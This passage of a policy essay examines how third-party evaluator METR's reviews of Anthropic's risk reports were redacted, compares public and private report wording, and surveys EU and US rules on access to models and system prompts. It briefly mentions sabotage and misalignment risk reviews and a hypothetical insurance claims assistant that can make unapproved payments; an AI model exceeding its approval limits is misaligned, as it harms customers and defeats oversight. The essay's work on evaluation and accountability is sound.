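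The table helps readers decide which conclusions to trust. The estimate that progress has roughly doubled has fairly good public support, because the benchmark analysis alone gives 1.9. Readers have to take METR's conclusion about bottlenecks almost entirely on trust. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among its central conclusions that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

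The missing evidence might not have settled these questions. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. But that ambiguity is why other experts would want to examine it. The people who saw it didn't fully agree, since most but not all of the METR team endorsed the main estimate.

Anthropic also narrowed the review partway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so there was nothing to redact. Readers know about the check only because METR disclosed that Anthropic had dropped it. The insurer could likewise avoid having to redact a finding about its tool code by withdrawing the code from the evaluation in the second week. The evaluator therefore needs the right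 to report changes of scope as well as redactions.

METR made two further disclosures that affect how much trust it deserves. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the process and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Both disclosures count in its favour, but disclosing the pressure to keep access doesn't remove it.

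### The narrower right announced in October

Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment was broader than the one it had announced in October. This is probably because METR had begun work two months before the announcement.

Another METR review supports this explanation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic engaged them before the October announcement and could veto their review or redact any part of it. They expected future work to have different terms.

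Narrower grounds for redaction might not have saved much of the evidence, however. In its October announcement, Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, and these were central to METR's subject. Similarly, a right to redact only the insurer's tool code would matter little in a review of the assistant's politeness but could remove nearly all the evidence in a review of unapproved payments.

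A company's right to redact is also a poor guide to what it will redact. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under a full veto, yet Anthropic made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so there was less to hide. Readers therefore need to know how a company used its rights in each case, which they can't learn from the contract alone.

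### Two versions of Anthropic's Risk Report

METR's access also allowed a rare comparison between what a company tells the public and what it writes privately. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report assessing the dangers of its own models and gave METR a private version. In a companion to its November assessment, METR reviewed the section on automated research.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI in the public version as significant but "not yet" a doubling. The private version was much less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than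 "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But a reader would naturally take "not yet" to mean that some distance remained, and the private version shows that Anthropic wasn't sure of this. Removing the underlying figures could protect a trade secret. But a rival would probably gain little from learning that the factor might be slightly above 2, so removing that doubt mainly made Anthropic sound more certain than it was.

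The change of wording concerned an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The insurer could mislead customers in the same way. "The assistant can't make large payments without approval" would be true even if the €200 fault remained, and most customers would find it reassuring. The evaluator should therefore compare the insurer's public summary with the full report before publication, and be free to say so if the summary is misleading.

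Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses both the company's argument and the redactions it made for the public version. This check gives readers some protection against a company that labels an embarrassing passage a trade secret.

But checking the redactions doesn't cover evidence that the company never included. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. The Risk Report still relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR didn't review whether it was appropriate to leave out the rest.

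Evaluators with access to unpublished material can find errors in such summaries. In its original review of the February report, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. It also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the level of risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but thought the report hadn't adequately established this. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with the conclusion would have missed that criticism.

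### The Frontier Risk Report's redaction statement

METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

This statement is weaker than it sounds because the procedure let the companies redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR calls this judgment subjective and says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, to preserve its working relationships. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

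Companies could also leave the project silently at any point before they approved information for the report. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell from the report whether any others joined and left. If companies with worse practices were more likely to leave, the results would make the industry look better than it is.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, only to give them notice, and made minor edits in response. METR describes the process as an improvement on earlier arrangements but not as robust accountability.

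The November assessment withheld more evidence but included more detail about what was missing. A table of redactions lets readers judge for themselves whether the missing material matters, while a short statement that it doesn't requires them to rely on the evaluator's judgment. The insurer's evaluator should therefore list every redaction with a neutral label, such as "payment threshold" or "four fraud signs", even if it thinks none of them matters.

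### What European law compels

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily, and companies can refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Some laws now limit the choice to refuse, mostly for developers.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the most direct power of access. Under Article 92, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer complies with the Act when documents alone don't show this. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to impose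 fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep trade secrets confidential, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The confidentiality duty doesn't apply where the Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

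Article 92 concerns models and doesn't mention system prompts or scaffolds. But Article 75 lets the AI Office supervise products that a developer builds on its own model, so the Office could examine the configuration of ChatGPT or the Claude apps. Neither article lets the Office demand the system prompt of an insurer that uses another company's model.

Developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to send the AI Office a report that includes the system prompt. They also agree to test each model with scaffolds and tools similar to those it will be used with, and to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and can't find anyone suitable. The public gets at most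 a summary, from which signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

Under the Code, the regulator already receives the system prompt and the public receives a summary. But a disclosed prompt can be incomplete. Patsakis and colleagues compared leaked prompts with the ones Anthropic had published and found that the leaked ones were more than six times as long, mostly because of tool instructions. The AI Office should make sure it receives the full text given to the model.

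### What American law compels

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The summary must state to what extent outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require a developer to use any.

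SB 53 has the clearest rules on redaction. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The description resembles METR's table, except that the company writes it itself. Keeping the information for five years means the evidence should still exist if a court orders its release or the trade secret loses its value in that time.

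New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this requirement as a first among state laws. An auditor can hardly judge a developer's safeguards without examining the classifiers and routing, if the developer relies on them to control a serious risk. The audits could therefore cover much of a developer's own configuration, though not the insurer's.

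The federal government relies on a voluntary framework. An executive order in June 2026 called for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this works like licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

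In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether government testers get the system prompt, the scaffold and the final safeguards, or only the model. Early access also has a drawback, because a company may still be changing its safeguards 30 days before release, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5.

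| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach system prompts and scaffolds? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers of general-purpose models | Not by name; Article 75 helps where a developer also makes the product |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Yes: the system prompt goes to the AI Office, and tests use realistic scaffolds |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Not by name; safety frameworks may describe some safeguards |
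| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Not by name; safety frameworks may describe some safeguards |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Possibly, where an audit examines safeguards |
| US pre-release framework | Developers of the most capable models, voluntarily | Unknown |

None of these rules lets an outsider demand the insurer's configuration. The AI Act has separate rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, which let national authorities demand documents and, if other checks prove insufficient, source code. The high-risk list includes software that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not an assistant that handles claims for burst pipes. The insurer's main duty under the Act for the claims assistant is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

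The insurer's ordinary regulator is more likely to see its prompt. Under Solvency II, the EU's main insurance law, supervisors can require insurers to provide the information needed for supervision, and must keep it secret. A supervisor worried about unfair claims decisions could probably use this power to ask for the fraud signs, though lawmakers didn't write it with chatbots in mind. Many other deployers, such as a shop with a customer-service bot, have no comparable supervisor.

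### Whether readers should accept redacted conclusions

METR thinks its November redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI risk is premature because companies don't yet make standardized claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. A financial auditor can sign a one-page opinion because readers know the rules behind it, but AI evaluators have no such rules, so their readers need more of the evidence.

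The case for redaction is also strong here. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. If so, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was studying. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial motive. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Both motives can be real, and outsiders can't judge how much each influenced the redactions without seeing the passages.

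Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. He is probably right that Anthropic wouldn't have opened its training data to anyone who could publish all of it. METR let companies quietly withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report for similar reasons. But nobody has tested how much publication a company would tolerate before it ended access, and companies have an incentive to understate how much they would accept. The argument for limiting publication also doesn't hold where the law compels access, because the company can't withdraw.

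A developer could also share an unredacted report in confidence with a parliamentary committee. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on November 27 for the unredacted METR report. White refused on December 4, citing the same risk of accelerating other developers, although Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted the case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that it didn't justify withholding the material from a committee that would read it in confidence.

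Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic says its concern is about rivals, and letting a few people read the report in a guarded room would give rivals very little. Politicians could still leak it, as evaluators could, and they may lack the expertise to interpret training data. Anthropic could reduce both problems by letting a technical adviser read the report on the company's premises and answer the committee's questions. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

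A second evaluator could read the hidden evidence instead. If METR had a 20% chance of misreading it and another team independently had the same chance, both would misread it only 4% of the time. Real evaluators share training, friends and assumptions, so the benefit would be smaller. Brundage and colleagues propose a more permanent nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could set standards and revoke an evaluator's accreditation. It could check whether an evaluator had described a company's secrets fairly without publishing them.
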